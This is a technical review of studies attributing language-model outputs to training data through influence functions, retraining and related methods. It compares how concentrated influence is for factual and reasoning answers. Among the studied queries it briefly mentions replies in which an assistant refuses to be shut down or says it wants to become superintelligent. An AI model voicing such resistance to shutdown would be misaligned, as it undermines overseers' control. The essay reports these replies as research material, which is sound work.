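Grosse and colleagues asked whether a model's outputs draw mainly on a few training sequences or combine information from many. They scanned just over 5 million unfiltered sequences with their 52-billion-parameter model for eight queries and fitted several standard distributions to the top 500 scores for each. A power law fitted best for most queries. The alternatives they list, such as the exponential and the Weibull, don't include the log-normal, which can look almost as straight as a power law over a short stretch of a log-log plot.

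They then tested whether the power law was a plausible fit by drawing artificial samples from the fitted law and calculating the fraction that deviated from it more than the real scores did. A fraction of 0.1 or below counts against the law. Two queries came out at 0.01, and a third, in which an assistant announces that it wants to become superintelligent, came out at exactly 0.10. One of the two queries at 0.01 was the query about water, which is also one of the three said to have an infinite standard deviation. So "roughly a power law" is a fair summary for most queries, but the exponent for water doesn't deserve much trust.

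Grosse and colleagues measured the top-k share on their 22-billion-parameter model. Depending on the query, the top 1% of sequences held between 12% and 52% of the total positive influence, a distribution they call highly sparse. If half the sequences had positive influence and it were spread evenly among them, the top 1% would hold 2%.

Sparse is a relative term, though, since the top 1% of a 5-million-sequence scan is still 50,000 sequences. If they hold 52% of the influence, the effective number of documents could be anywhere from 4, with one sequence holding nearly all of that share, to about 180,000, with the 50,000 holding equal parts of it. The share alone therefore can't show whether a model is reciting one document or drawing on many.

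Grosse and colleagues judge concentration by the size of the influence scores. On the 52-billion-parameter model, scores above 0.1 were rare, and no single sequence scored above 1 for any of the eight queries. A score of 1 is 1 nat, and they reason that the completions contain much more information than that, so the model must have learned to produce each one from the combined contributions of many sequences. In their reading, influence is heavy-tailed but still spread over many sequences, so typical model behaviour doesn't come from memorising a few of them.

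This is convincing for the longer replies. The refusal to be shut down is five sentences long, and a sequence that scores 0.1 explains very little of it. The argument is less convincing for short factual completions. "Hydrogen and oxygen" is three words, and if the model gives them a high probability, their total loss might be less than 1 nat. A score of 0.1 would then be a substantial part of that total. Influence per nat, which Ruis and colleagues later adopted, would have settled this, but Grosse and colleagues report raw scores.

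The absence of scores above 1 also applies only to the scanned sample, which could easily have missed a page containing the answer nearly word for word. Grosse and colleagues partly address this by also searching with a filter that favours shared words, which should find any near-copies. For the replies in which the assistant plays a dangerous AI, this search found no near-identical sentences.

### What happens to the negative scores

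Grosse and colleagues call the top 1% share "a very crude measure". It adds up only the positive scores, and they suspect that this makes influence look less concentrated than it is. Part of the distribution may behave like a random walk, in which thousands of irrelevant sequences each push the completion's probability slightly up or down and largely cancel out. Counting only the upward pushes makes these sequences seem to contribute a lot.

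In a variation on query A, ten documents score 0.02 and the other 990 are pure noise, half at 0.002 and half at −0.002. The noise cancels, so the ten documents account for the entire net effect. But the positive scores add up to 1.19, and the ten documents contribute only 0.2 of that, or 17%. The effective number is about 237, even though only ten documents matter.

Adding up all the signed scores doesn't work either, since they would sum to zero at an exact minimum. Grosse and colleagues say they know of no good way to correct the share. The exponent is less affected because it depends only on the largest scores, where small random errors matter least, though an erroneously large score would distort it.

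Comparing shares between studies also requires care because the percentages are of different totals. Grosse and colleagues take the top percentage of all sequences in the scan, while Ruis and colleagues take it of only the documents with positive influence. If half the documents have positive influence, the top 1% of all documents is the top 2% of those with positive influence.

### From shared words to shared themes

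The kind of document that ranks highest changes with model size. Grosse and colleagues compared models with 810 million and 52 billion parameters on the same queries, and describe this change as one of their most consistent findings. The table lists examples from near the top of the rankings, with their raw influence scores.

| Query | 810 million parameters | 52 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
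| An assistant refuses to trade harmlessness for helpfulness, warning of "a race to the bottom" | A comment on parody that contains the same phrase (0.681) | A discussion of how to design an AI agent's objectives (0.126) |
| Inflation is often measured using the Consumer Price Index | An economics text that names the index (0.122) | Study questions on GDP that name the index (0.055) |
| Deliberately false facts about Canada, including the band Nickelback | A post on Nickelback's Grammy nomination (2.570) | Satire about Brexit on a Scottish island (0.096) |
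| How many clips Natalia sold in April and May | A legal text on clips that hold up a lift (0.411) | A worked trigonometry problem (0.083) |
| A plan to produce a large number of paperclips | The word "paper" repeated hundreds of times (0.910) | An article on machines that want to preserve themselves (0.075) |

The smaller model's top sequences mostly share words with the query, while the larger model's share a subject or a kind of task. For a query in which an assistant declined to be shut down, the smaller model's top sequences were about the Anglican church in colonial America and a coalition crisis in Israel, and shared phrases like "continue existing" with the reply. The larger model's were a scene from a novel in which the computer Hal seems lonely, a story about a man dying of thirst in a desert, and a comic dialogue between the parts of a chronically ill body. The inflation query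 is the exception to this pattern in the table. At every model size, the top 100 sequences for simple factual queries often contained the information needed to answer them.

In all five cases the scores also fall as model size increases, by a factor of between 2 and 27. The largest model had no scores above 1, but the smallest did. The Nickelback post's score of 2.570 would multiply the probability of the whole reply by about 13. Five examples chosen for display can't establish that larger models rely less on single documents. The scores are also raw, and a larger model usually assigns a given text a higher probability, which leaves fewer nats for any document to contribute.

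Ruis and colleagues, who do divide by the number of nats, found the reverse. The most influential documents had larger scores per nat in their 35-billion-parameter model than in their 7-billion one, even on the questions given to both models. The difference in units and their narrower range of model sizes may each explain some of this disagreement. Both studies found that models of different sizes draw on different documents. Across the 36 prompts that Ruis and colleagues gave to both models, the correlation between the two models' scores averaged only 0.02.

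Even the largest model's influences were not fully abstract. Grosse and colleagues measured how much a training sequence of English sentences followed by their Mandarin translations influenced a translation from English into Mandarin. The sequence scored 0.116, but when they put each Mandarin sentence before the English one, the score fell to 0.030, barely more than the 0.020 for the Mandarin text alone. The content was the same, so if the sequence helped with translation in general, it should have done so in either order. They caution that this is a result about influence functions, and that full training might still generalise across word order.

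### Retraining on random subsets

All of these figures are estimates from a formula. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, instead measured influence by retraining, which was feasible because their models were small. They used collections of news articles, general web pages and English Wikipedia. For each collection, they kept about 2.1 million documents and trained 400 models with roughly 112 million parameters, each on a random quarter of the documents.

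Each document was therefore in the training data of about 100 of the 400 models. Its counterfactual influence on a text is the average accuracy of those models on that text minus the average accuracy of the models that were not trained on the document. Accuracy is the proportion of tokens for which the model's top prediction for the next token is correct. When the document and the text are the same, Zhang and colleagues call the result counterfactual memorisation. It is high for a document that models predict well only if they were trained on it.

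This design has two advantages over leave-one-out retraining. The same 400 models are used for every document, so there is no need to train a new pair for each. Averaging over many models also removes most of the randomness of individual training runs, which would otherwise hide the effect of one document. To check that they had trained enough models, Zhang and colleagues split the models into separate groups and compared the memorisation rankings from each. The rankings already agreed closely with 96 models per group.

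They then computed the influence of every training document on texts kept out of training. For a typical news article, each training document had close to zero influence. A few articles had one or several training documents with far more influence than the rest, whose influence remained tiny.

In the strongest case Zhang and colleagues show, the influence was 0.378, meaning that training on one document raised the share of an article's tokens that the models predicted correctly by about 38 percentage points. The document and the article were the same Reuters report on a dig in an Israeli cave, crawled from two nearly identical web addresses. The influence was 0.121 between two versions of a news agency story about Pope Benedict XVI, 0.067 between two differently worded reports of the same ice hockey game, and 0.036 between two reports of a turkey recall. The researchers could see no relationship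 between pairs with an influence below 0.02.

Memorisation was far more common than influence on other texts. Only 0.5% of the news articles used for training had memorisation scores that never rose above 0.1, so nearly every article noticeably helped the models predict its own text at some stage. Unusual text, such as text in capitals, tables and passages in several languages, scored highest. Pages built from a common template, such as daily notices about stock options, scored very low because the models could learn the template from other pages that used it.

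A document usually needed a high memorisation score to influence another text strongly, because it had to contain something that few other documents did. But above a score of about 0.4, the largest influence that documents had on any held-out text dropped. Zhang and colleagues suggest that many of these documents are low-quality text that a model can only memorise and that doesn't help it predict anything else. In other cases, the held-out set may have contained no related text.

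They also measured influence on 24,576 articles written by Grover, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on the full news collection. The strongest influences were about half as large as those on real articles. This is a loose test, because they estimated the influence with their own small models, which had seen only part of Grover's training data.

Zhang and colleagues' results support Grosse and colleagues' reading without relying on an approximation of curvature. Most texts had no strong influencer, even though the training conditions favoured concentrated influence. Each model trained on its roughly half a million documents 60 times and began to overfit after about five passes, so it had far more opportunity to memorise individual documents than a large model that sees most of its corpus once.

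However, the measurements can't show how the weaker influence is distributed. With a noise floor of around 0.02, an article that depends a little on a thousand documents looks the same as one that depends on none of them. Accuracy also doesn't change when a document raises the probability of the right token from 10% to 30% but another token remains the top guess. So retraining gives no top 1% share or exponent to compare with the figures from influence functions.

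### Newer and open models

The two studies that report the distribution of influence over millions of pretraining documents, Grosse and colleagues and Ruis and colleagues, both used companies' private models and data. A limited search found no study from 2025 or 2026 that reports a top-k share or tail exponent for each query over the pretraining corpus of an open or more recent model. Three recent studies of open models address different but related questions.

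Meeus and colleagues measured the complete distribution of influence, but only for a small set of fine-tuning data. They trained 1,000 copies of GPT-Neo, an open model with 1.3 billion parameters, each on a random half of 1,500 question-and-answer records. From the differences in loss, they calculated the influence of every record on the prediction of each record in the set, including itself. For records without near-duplicates in the set, the largest influence was on average 9.1 times the second largest, compared with 1.3 times for records with near-duplicates. A large margin is expected here, because each predicted text was itself a training record, and a record has the most influence on its own prediction. An answer to a new question has no such record, so the experiment doesn't show how far its most influential document would stand out.

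*Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues, 2026) uses real pretraining data but no queries. It studies the Pythia models, an open family ranging from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, with public training data and 154 saved snapshots per model. It defines an example's influence as how much closer training on it moves the weights to their final values. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, at most around 1% of examples moved the weights away from their final values in the first half of training, compared with 8 to 10% near the end.

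Nishida and colleagues also rescaled the contributions to run from zero to one and sorted the examples into five equal groups by how hard they were to predict. In the middle of training, the hardest fifth made about 25% of the total contribution and the easiest fifth about 15%. These shares look much more even than a top 1% that holds half the influence, but the rescaling changes the shares, and averaging over a fifth of the examples would conceal any single dominant one. More importantly, an example that matters a great deal for one answer and not at all for any other could easily have an unremarkable effect on the weights as a whole.

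In *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) asked 11 open models to answer questions and then state how confident they were in the answer. For each reply, they searched the training data for ten examples that shared words with the question and answer, and ten that shared words with the request for a confidence level. They scored each example by the cosine similarity between its gradient and the reply's, separately for pretraining and later training. Because they scored only a few dozen preselected examples per reply, the scores can't show how influence is distributed over a corpus.

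Xia and colleagues provide a real case in which the choice of summary changed the result. For OLMo2-13B, an open model with 13 billion parameters, the most influential example was more often about confidence than about the question, but the average score was higher for the ten examples about the question. When the examples were compared in pairs, those about the question again did worse, winning only 0.78 comparisons for every one they lost. Xia and colleagues warn that relying only on the most influential examples can be misleading.

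## Do reasoning answers draw on training data differently from factual answers?

The Everest question and the sum (7 − 4) × 7 come from a study in which Ruis and colleagues compared recalled facts with worked answers. They ranked the same sample of 5 million pretraining documents 100 times for each of two models. They conclude that the models' approach to reasoning is "unlike retrieval" and relies on procedural knowledge, meaning text that shows how to do a kind of task. According to their blog post, the lead author had expected the opposite. Most of their results support the conclusion to some degree, but their measurement of how concentrated the influence is provides evidence against it.

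### Two models and three tasks

The 7B and 35B models belong to Cohere's Command R series, and Cohere trained both on the same data. For each model, Ruis and colleagues wrote 40 reasoning questions, 20 from each of two tasks that the model could solve at least 80% of the time:

- two-step arithmetic for the smaller model, such as (5 − 3) × 12, with numbers from 0 to 20 and a positive answer;
- the slope of the line through two points for both models, with coordinates from 0 to 100;
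- linear equations for the larger model, such as 5x + 21 = 91, where the answer had to be positive and the unknown had to be called x.

None of the answers involved fractions. These restrictions were necessary because the models became unreliable without them.

The influence scores cover each model's whole reply, including its step-by-step working. For the points (93, 28) and (74, 47), the smaller model correctly found differences of −19 and 19 and a ratio of −1. It then needlessly multiplied the ratio by −1, which should have given 1, but it wrote −1, the correct answer.

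Each model also got 40 factual questions and answered 20 correctly and 20 incorrectly. Sixteen of the questions were the same for both models. The larger model's questions were more obscure, such as the year in which the Beinecke Library opened.

Finally, each model got 20 control questions that resembled the others but contained their own answers. In one, the model is told that the tallest mountain on the planet Zog is Wirtu, at 29,029 feet, and is then asked for that mountain's name and height. In another, it is told that the slope of a line is −22 and is then asked for the slope. The model needs no stored fact for the first and no calculation for the second, so these questions help show which patterns come from wording alone.

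### Documents that help with a whole task

If a model applies one procedure to every slope question, a document that helps with one should help with the others. Ruis and colleagues tested this by correlating the influence scores of all 5 million documents for every pair of questions. In the smaller model, the correlation averaged 0.32 between two slope questions and 0.06 between two factual questions. In the larger model, the average for factual questions was 0.03.

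They also found the highest correlation between any question of a given type and an unrelated question, then counted how many pairs of questions within that type had a higher correlation.

| Questions | Model | Pairs above the highest unrelated correlation | Highest correlation within the type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 7B | 84 of 190 | 0.96 |
| Slopes | 7B | 120 of 190 | 0.88 |
| Slopes | 35B | 138 of 190 | 0.96 |
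| Linear equations | 35B | 34 of 190 | 0.95 |
| Facts | 7B | 5 of 780 | 0.63 |
| Facts | 35B | 0 of 780 | below the threshold |

Linear equations are the exception among the reasoning tasks, with an average correlation of only 0.16. Ruis and colleagues attribute most of that correlation to superficial similarities, which they connect with the model's weaker grasp of the task. Influence was shared only within a narrow type of question, as they found no evidence that documents which help with linear equations also help with slopes, although both tasks involve subtraction and division.

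The p-values for the correlations within tasks are all below 0.00000004. But with 5 million documents, even a correlation of 0.002 has a p-value of about 0.00001 if the documents are independent, so only the size of the correlations is informative.

### Is it the procedure or the layout?

Answers to two slope questions can share wording and formatting as well as a formula. The larger model's reply for the points (94, 62) and (95, 19) matches its reply for (90, 20) and (94, 64) word for word, apart from the numbers, and their influence scores have a correlation of 0.89. In a pair from the smaller model, both slopes are −22 but one reply has fewer line breaks, and the correlation is 0.55. The comparison is loose because the pairs come from different models, but Ruis and colleagues accept that formatting drives some of the correlation.

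The control questions show that a shared topic isn't enough to produce a high correlation. When asked about a line with a slope of −22, the smaller model recites the definition of a slope before answering, yet that question's correlation with the real slope questions averages only 0.05.

Layout is harder to rule out as a cause. Two control questions, one about children on a bus and one about marbles in a jar, got one-line replies of the same form and had a correlation of 0.38. Two factual questions, on the symbol for gold and the name for a housefly larva, had a correlation of 0.63. They share no procedure, but both replies repeat the question and put the answer in quotation marks. Both correlations are higher than the average for pairs of slope questions in the same model. But two control questions with very different replies had a correlation of 0.35 in the larger model, so layout can't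 be the only cause either.

A better control would keep the layout of a worked slope answer but change the procedure. For example, the model could calculate the distance between two points, using the same headings and line breaks. If the influence scores for these distance answers correlated with those for slope answers almost as strongly as the scores for different slope answers correlate with one another, the layout would explain most of the correlation among slope answers.

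Scoring the whole reply has a related problem. A token contributes little to the gradient if the model was almost certain of it. When a model can do a sum reliably, the digits may be among the tokens it is most certain of, so much of the score could come from choices of wording. Ruis and colleagues observe that the numbers hardly seem to affect the correlations. They suggest that the attention layers, which their method mostly ignores, may determine the numbers.

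If so, a correlation of 0.89 is good evidence that the model learned how to set out a slope calculation from the same documents each time, but much weaker evidence about how it gets −43 from 19 − 62. Scoring only the digits would address the question more directly.

### Less influence per nat

Ruis and colleagues also added up the influence per nat from the top of each ranking downwards. The total was usually lower for reasoning questions than for factual ones at every depth, and it varied less among reasoning questions than among factual ones. They infer that the models depend less on any single document when reasoning, and that facts depend on specific, infrequent documents, which a random sample may or may not contain.

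The difference was greater in the larger model. In the blog post, Ruis and colleagues compare the two models on the prompts they share, using the 50,000 most influential documents for each. For factual prompts, 81% of the influence scores were higher in the 35B model, by an average factor of 1.9. For slope prompts, 54% were higher, by an average factor of 1.3. This suggests that the larger model learns more from the same documents, mainly about facts.

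The control questions make it harder to treat high influence per nat as a sign of recall. Both kinds of control had larger and more variable influence than the reasoning questions, yet no page in the training data gives the height of Wirtu, which the model only had to copy from the prompt.

Replies to both the controls and the factual questions are usually short. In the examples that Ruis and colleagues print, most take up one or two sentences, while a worked slope answer runs to several lines. Length could lower the scores even if the model answers entirely from memory. Suppose a reply contains one fact and 2 nats of information, and one page accounts for 0.2 of those nats. That page scores 0.1 per nat. If a reply instead contains ten such facts, each from its own page, it has 20 nats and each page scores only 0.01 per nat, although the model has recalled everything. Dividing by nats corrects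 for the total length of a reply, but not for the number of separate facts or steps in it. A worked answer contains several steps, so some of the difference in scores may have nothing to do with reasoning.

### More concentrated influence for reasoning

A model that recalls a fact from a few pages should have a steep ranking, with influence falling quickly after the first few documents. Ruis and colleagues say that one might expect steeper rankings for facts, but they found the opposite in the larger model. These are the average slopes for the top 500 documents, with both axes logarithmic:

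| Model and answers | Reasoning | Facts |
|---|---|---|
| 7B, correct | −0.36 | −0.34 |
| 7B, incorrect | −0.33 | −0.34 |
| 35B, correct | −0.36 | −0.32 |
| 35B, incorrect | −0.38 | −0.34 |

The difference between reasoning and factual answers has a p-value below 0.05 for the larger model's correct answers, and between 0.05 and 0.1 for the larger model's incorrect answers and the smaller model's correct ones. For the smaller model, the difference disappears when correct and incorrect answers are combined.

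The effect is small. At a slope of −0.36, the top document has 9.4 times the influence of the 500th, compared with 7.3 times at −0.32. Beyond the top 500, the larger model's most influential documents also held a bigger share of the total positive influence for reasoning than for facts. This is compatible with the lower influence per nat, but it contradicts the common summary that facts come from a few documents and reasoning from many. The result is not in the paper's abstract, but it is in the discussion, which describes influence as "less spread out for reasoning".

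Ruis and colleagues consider noise as one possible explanation. The steepest ranking, with a slope of −0.45, belongs to a question about the line through (41, 23) and (18, 92). The most influential document for that question is a page about a lunar eclipse in December 1946, as seen from an island in Kiribati. No other question has an unrelated document in first place, but irrelevant documents are more common in the larger model's rankings than in the smaller one's.

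But a single stray document can't explain such a steep slope. In a straight-line fit to 500 points, making the top score ten times larger would steepen the slope by only about 0.025, while this question's slope is 0.09 steeper than the average for correct reasoning answers. Noise would have to affect many of the top documents to produce that difference. Ruis and colleagues add that noise should affect factual questions and slope questions equally, so it doesn't easily explain a difference between them.

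They also suggest that a model must see a fact many times to memorise it. Influence on the answer would then be spread over many pages that repeat the fact. The top of the factual rankings gives this some support. Pages with Everest's height ranked 1st, 4th, 6th and 7th for that question. For a question about who painted 32 canvases of Campbell's soup cans, pages with the answer ranked 3rd, 13th, 27th, 31st and 63rd. News and general web pages also make up most of the pretraining data, and they are more likely to help with factual questions than with slope questions, so useful pages may keep appearing far down the ranking.

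Gaps in the sample could produce the same pattern, because a ranking looks flat when the sample lacks the few pages that state a fact, such as the opening year of the Beinecke Library. The larger model was asked more obscure questions and also had the flattest factual rankings. Researchers could distinguish this explanation from the effect of repetition by comparing facts whose answers appear in the sample with facts whose answers don't. Under either explanation, a steep ranking was not a sign of recall in this study.

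### What the influential documents contain

The case against retrieval therefore depends heavily on what the documents contain. Ruis and colleagues first divided each document's score by the length of its gradient to reduce noise. They then searched the top 100 documents for answers by hand, using keywords, and had Command R+, a model with about 100 billion parameters, read the top 500. They confirmed any answers the model found themselves.

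Ruis and colleagues found the answer for 55% of factual questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger one. For reasoning questions, the figures were 7.4% and zero. According to their blog post, these are percentages of the questions that the model answered correctly, so 55% means 11 of 20 facts and 7.4% means two reasoning questions. The two percentages for facts are not comparable because the larger model was asked more obscure questions.

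For facts that the models got wrong, the right answer appeared only once for each model. This is limited evidence, because a page with the right answer should make the model's wrong answer less likely, which would put the page near the bottom of the ranking. For example, the larger model named the dromedary as the smallest member of the camel family, so a page with the correct animal should rank low.

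The test was also stricter for reasoning questions than for factual ones, because the top 500 documents had to contain the answer to every step, though not necessarily in the same document. If each step's answer had an independent 50% chance of appearing, a three-step question would pass only one time in eight.

Ruis and colleagues provide figures that allow a fairer comparison. They searched part of the sample for pages containing answers, regardless of rank, and counted how many were in the top 0.02%.

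| Model | Pages with the answer to a reasoning step | In the top 0.02% | Pages with the answer to a factual question | In the top 0.02% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 43 | 9 (21%) | 73 | 35 (48%) |
| 35B | 7 | 4 (57%) | 17 | 15 (88%) |

The counts appear to include pages from the search of the top 500, which would raise all four percentages. The gap between facts and reasoning remains, but it is much narrower than 55% against 7.4%. One page, a post about a number puzzle, contains "4+5=9", a step in (5 + 4) × 2. It ranked 2,140th, outside the top 0.02% but ahead of more than 99.9% of the sample. The blog post's claim that there is "no evidence" of reliance on stored steps therefore seems too strong.

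However, a page that contains a step can be influential for another reason. A set of exercises on the order of operations ranked second for (5 − 3) × 12, and one of the exercises includes 5 − 3. But the page was also in the top ten for other arithmetic questions, 11 of the 20 in total, and most of those don't involve that subtraction, so it looks like a source of method. A pest-control company's page that calls housefly larvae maggots was in the top ten for only one question and looks like a source of one fact.

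Rates like these also depend on how well influence functions find pages that state facts. In a controlled test, *Under the Influence* (2026) found that such pages made up at most 35% of the top ten results, compared with up to 86% for examples of one grammatical pattern. The rankings may therefore miss some pages that the factual answers depend on.

The evidence that reasoning answers draw on procedures is strongest for slope questions. Documents that show how to calculate a slope appeared in the top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger one. One is a JavaScript function that divides y2 − y1 by x2 − x1, and another is a multiple-choice question on the formula. Ruis and colleagues found 20 different documents of this kind, seven in code and 13 in mathematical notation.

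Only eight of these documents appeared in the larger model's top 100 lists, for a total of 51 appearances. The smaller model's lists contained 18 of them, with 38 appearances. The larger model therefore apparently drew on fewer slope procedures and used each for more questions, which is consistent with learning a rule from a few sources. But a search for the word "slope" would also find these documents, so their presence in the lists doesn't by itself show that the model learned the formula from them.

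The procedures are less clear for the other tasks. Command R+ labelled nearly half of the top documents for arithmetic as doing similar operations on much larger or smaller numbers. For linear equations, its most common label was mathematics that contains such equations without solving them. Its labelling was imprecise, and Ruis and colleagues discarded the label for step-by-step reasoning because the model applied it to almost everything.

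Code was far more common in the rankings for reasoning questions than in the training data. For the smaller model, material from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, was 50 times as common among the top 50 documents as in the training data. For the larger model, it was 62 times as common. Other code was about twice as common in the middle part of the rankings, while for factual questions it was half as common. However, code was also over-represented among the documents that most reduced the probability of the replies, and it was over-represented for the reasoning controls, which need no calculation. Code clearly affects replies of this type, but the rankings don't show that it teaches the models to reason.

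### Could the sample have missed the decisive documents?

Ruis and colleagues raise a serious objection to their own conclusion. Each reasoning answer might depend heavily on a few rare documents that the sample missed. If so, the low influence per nat would result from the sampling, and the models might still be retrieving.

They reply that the top documents are clearly relevant, and that the sample contains answers to reasoning steps that were not very influential. The relevance of documents in the sample doesn't rule out more influential ones outside it. The second point is stronger, at least for arithmetic, where they found steps whose answers appeared outside the top 500 documents for 13 of the 20 questions. For slopes and linear equations together, they found only three such steps, which is too few to support a conclusion.

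They also cite the correlations within tasks and the control questions, which support the claim that the sampled documents contain something useful for the whole task. But the correlations would look the same if a model learned the layout of a slope calculation from common pages and recalled "62 − 19 = 43" from a rare one.

Their most convincing argument, which doesn't depend on the rankings, is that it would be strange for a model to learn to subtract and multiply small numbers from rare documents when such sums are everywhere. Four coordinates between 0 and 100 can combine in about 100 million ways, so even after excluding fractional slopes, few of the 20 slope questions are likely to have appeared whole in training. The objection therefore fails for whole answers and simple arithmetic, but the models may still recall two-digit subtractions, because there are only about 10,000 pairs of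 numbers between 0 and 100. Ruis and colleagues say that they offer evidence, not proof.

### The missing fine-tuning data

Ruis and colleagues took the replies from fine-tuned models but ranked only pretraining documents, using gradients from the base models. They defend leaving out the fine-tuning data by citing earlier work that found fine-tuning mainly enhances abilities a model already has.

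This defence is reasonable for a fact like Everest's height, or for the ability to subtract. It is weaker for the way a model sets out its steps, which is the sort of thing fine-tuning changes. Fine-tuning sets are also small compared with pretraining data, so a few hundred worked examples could have had a large and concentrated influence on the reasoning replies without appearing in any ranking. Since layout accounts for some of the correlation between questions, leaving fine-tuning data out of the rankings probably affects the reasoning results more than the factual ones.

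Ruis and colleagues used fine-tuning data to check whether their influence scores identify text that matters for accuracy. They fine-tuned a 7B model on 8,000 questions from DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark that includes some arithmetic. When they trained again without the 2,000 most influential examples, accuracy was 38%, compared with 43% without 2,000 chosen by a simpler gradient method and 57% without 2,000 chosen at random. The test supports the use of influence functions, but it doesn't show that they work equally well for pretraining, where each document is a far smaller part of the data.

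### Later studies of reasoning data

Kou, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?*, applied EK-FAC to fine-tuning, which the Cohere study left out. They fine-tuned Llama3-8B, an open base model, on about 100,000 mathematics examples and 75,000 coding examples, and estimated each example's influence on the average log-probability of 100 correct answers. Examples from the same subject had the most influence, but examples from each subject also helped with the other. Hard mathematics problems helped with both subjects more than easy ones did.

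This does not necessarily contradict Ruis and colleagues, who found that even questions about slopes and linear equations did not share influential documents. The studies measured different things. Averaging over 100 answers shows whether an example helps with a subject overall, while a correlation between two questions shows whether the same documents matter to both. Code could be moderately useful for mathematics in general without any two mathematics questions depending on the same code.

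Kou and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 17,000 long worked solutions written by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Hard mathematics and coding problems had the most influence on mathematics, and easy coding problems had the most influence on code. They tested this by replacing easy mathematics problems with hard ones and hard coding problems with easy ones, then training again. As a check, they also made the opposite changes.

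| Training data | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10.0% | 6.7% | 77.2% | 33.8% |
| Harder mathematics, easier code | 20.0% | 16.7% | 78.2% | 35.3% |
| Easier mathematics, harder code | 13.0% | 10.0% | 76.4% | 30.0% |

The first three columns are mathematics tests and the last is a coding test. The recommended mixture did best on all four, but AIME, a school competition, has only 30 problems a year, so the rise from 10% to 20% means three more problems solved. The opposite mixture also beat the original on both AIME tests. The coding results agree better with the influence scores than the mathematics results do.

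When Kou and colleagues divided influence among the tokens of the worked solutions, much of it fell on words that organise the text. In mathematics, these included "Wait", "However", "Therefore" and openings such as "Okay, so I". In code, they were headings and syntactic punctuation. Kou and colleagues take the connecting words as signs of logical structure, but the result is also consistent with influence on a long worked answer reflecting its form at least as much as its calculations. When they removed passages that search for another approach after the right answer has been reached, accuracy on MATH500 after retraining fell from 77.2% to 73.8%. So at least some of what looks like form affects accuracy.

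Kou and colleagues did not replicate the earlier comparison, because they did not include factual questions or measure how concentrated the influence was. A limited search of research papers found no replication on an open model, or on any model newer than the two from Cohere. Two studies of the open OLMo 2 models approach the question without ranking documents by influence. *LUMOS* (2026) sorts factual and reasoning questions by whether they appear in the models' public training data, so researchers can compare how the models behave on seen and unseen questions of each kind.

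*Train Once, Answer All* (2025) reports an experiment that replaced 0.09% of the pretraining data of a 1-billion-parameter model with synthetic mathematics problems whose solutions had at most ten steps. The model did much better on such problems than the ordinary version, and could also solve problems harder than any in training, including one that needed 11 steps. This supports the idea that a model can learn a procedure from pretraining text and extend it. It also shows that a very small share of the data can teach the procedure, so a learned procedure need not have diffuse influence.

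The comparison of facts with reasoning therefore still depends on two private models from 2024 and on school-level sums, slopes and equations. The larger model reached 80% on the equations only when they were restricted to positive values of x. Later models trained to write long chains of reasoning can solve much harder problems, which are less likely to have a stored answer for each step. These models also learn more of their method after pretraining, so ranking only pretraining documents would miss more of what shaped their answers.

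## Does concentrated influence mean retrieval, and diffuse influence a rule?

Influence scores are estimates, and some are wrong. Even if every score were exact, a concentrated ranking might not mean that the model retrieved its answer, and a diffuse one might not mean that it applied a rule.

There is a good argument that retrieving a fact should produce concentrated influence and applying a rule should produce diffuse influence. Suppose an obscure library could have opened in any of 200 years. With no other clues, a model can give the right year a probability of only 1/200, which is a loss of 5.3 nats. If only three training pages state the year and the model is nearly certain of it, those three pages together must account for nearly all of the 5.3-nat improvement. By contrast, if 100,000 worked sums teach subtraction, removing any one leaves 99,999 that teach it almost as well, so no single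 document can matter much.

Retraining experiments provide some support for this. When Zhang and colleagues found a training document with a very strong influence on a news article, the document and the article were versions of the same report.

However, both arguments go from the mechanism to the pattern of influence it should produce. Researchers have to infer the mechanism from the pattern, which works only if retrieval rarely produces diffuse influence and rules rarely produce concentrated influence.

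### Diffuse influence from repeated documents

An influence ranking scores each training page separately, so it can miss the influence that several pages have together. Suppose five pages state a fact and a model can learn it from any one of them. Removing one page from the training data doesn't change the model's answer, so each page has zero influence, even though the model couldn't answer if all five were removed. Even an exact ranking would place these pages level with irrelevant ones.

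Real models learn more gradually from repetition. The numbers in this table are invented, but the diminishing returns are realistic.

| Copies in the training data | Log-probability of the answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6.0 | 0.2% |
| 1 | −3.0 | 5% |
| 2 | −2.0 | 14% |
| 3 | −1.5 | 22% |
| 4 | −1.2 | 30% |
| 5 | −1.0 | 37% |

If there is one copy, its influence is 3.0 nats. If there are five, removing any one of them lowers the answer's log-probability by only 0.2 nats, even though the model is about seven times as likely to give the answer as it was with one copy. Dividing each score by the nats in the completion reduces the ratio between them from 15 to 5.

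Meeus and colleagues found the same effect in their fine-tuned copies of GPT-Neo, where the largest influence stood out far less for records with near-duplicates. Of their 1,500 question-and-answer records, 1,000 were unique. The other 500 were 100 records in five versions each, the original and four copies with one token of the answer replaced at random. They measured each record's self-influence, which is how much training on the record reduces the model's loss on it. They also had a model trained on all 1,500 records answer the questions, and compared its answers with the originals using BLEU, which measures overlap in wording from 0 to 1.

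| Average | Unique records | Records with near-duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| Self-influence | 1.410 | 0.495 |
| BLEU | 0.070 | 0.363 |

The model had trained on five versions of each record with near-duplicates, so it unsurprisingly reproduced these records far more faithfully than unique ones. But their self-influence was only about a third as high. Each model trained on a random half of the records, so when one version was missing, an average of two of the other four were still present. All four were missing only one time in 16. Self-influence therefore compared roughly three copies with two for these records, a difference of 0.5 nats in the invented table, but one copy with none for a unique record.

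The model's recall was far from perfect even with near-duplicates. When asked where the name "Chilean sea bass" came from, it repeated most of the original answer word for word. But it credited the name to a John L. L. Smith in the 1960s, whereas the original credits Lee Lantz in 1977.

Naturally occurring near-duplicates can also have this effect. Meeus and colleagues also trained 1,000 image classifiers using 20,000 photographs from CIFAR-10. They looked for photographs with above-average self-influence whose most influential photograph had only slightly more influence than the next. In the most extreme case, the photograph had an influence of 0.6680 on its own classification, and a near-duplicate already in the dataset had 0.6681.

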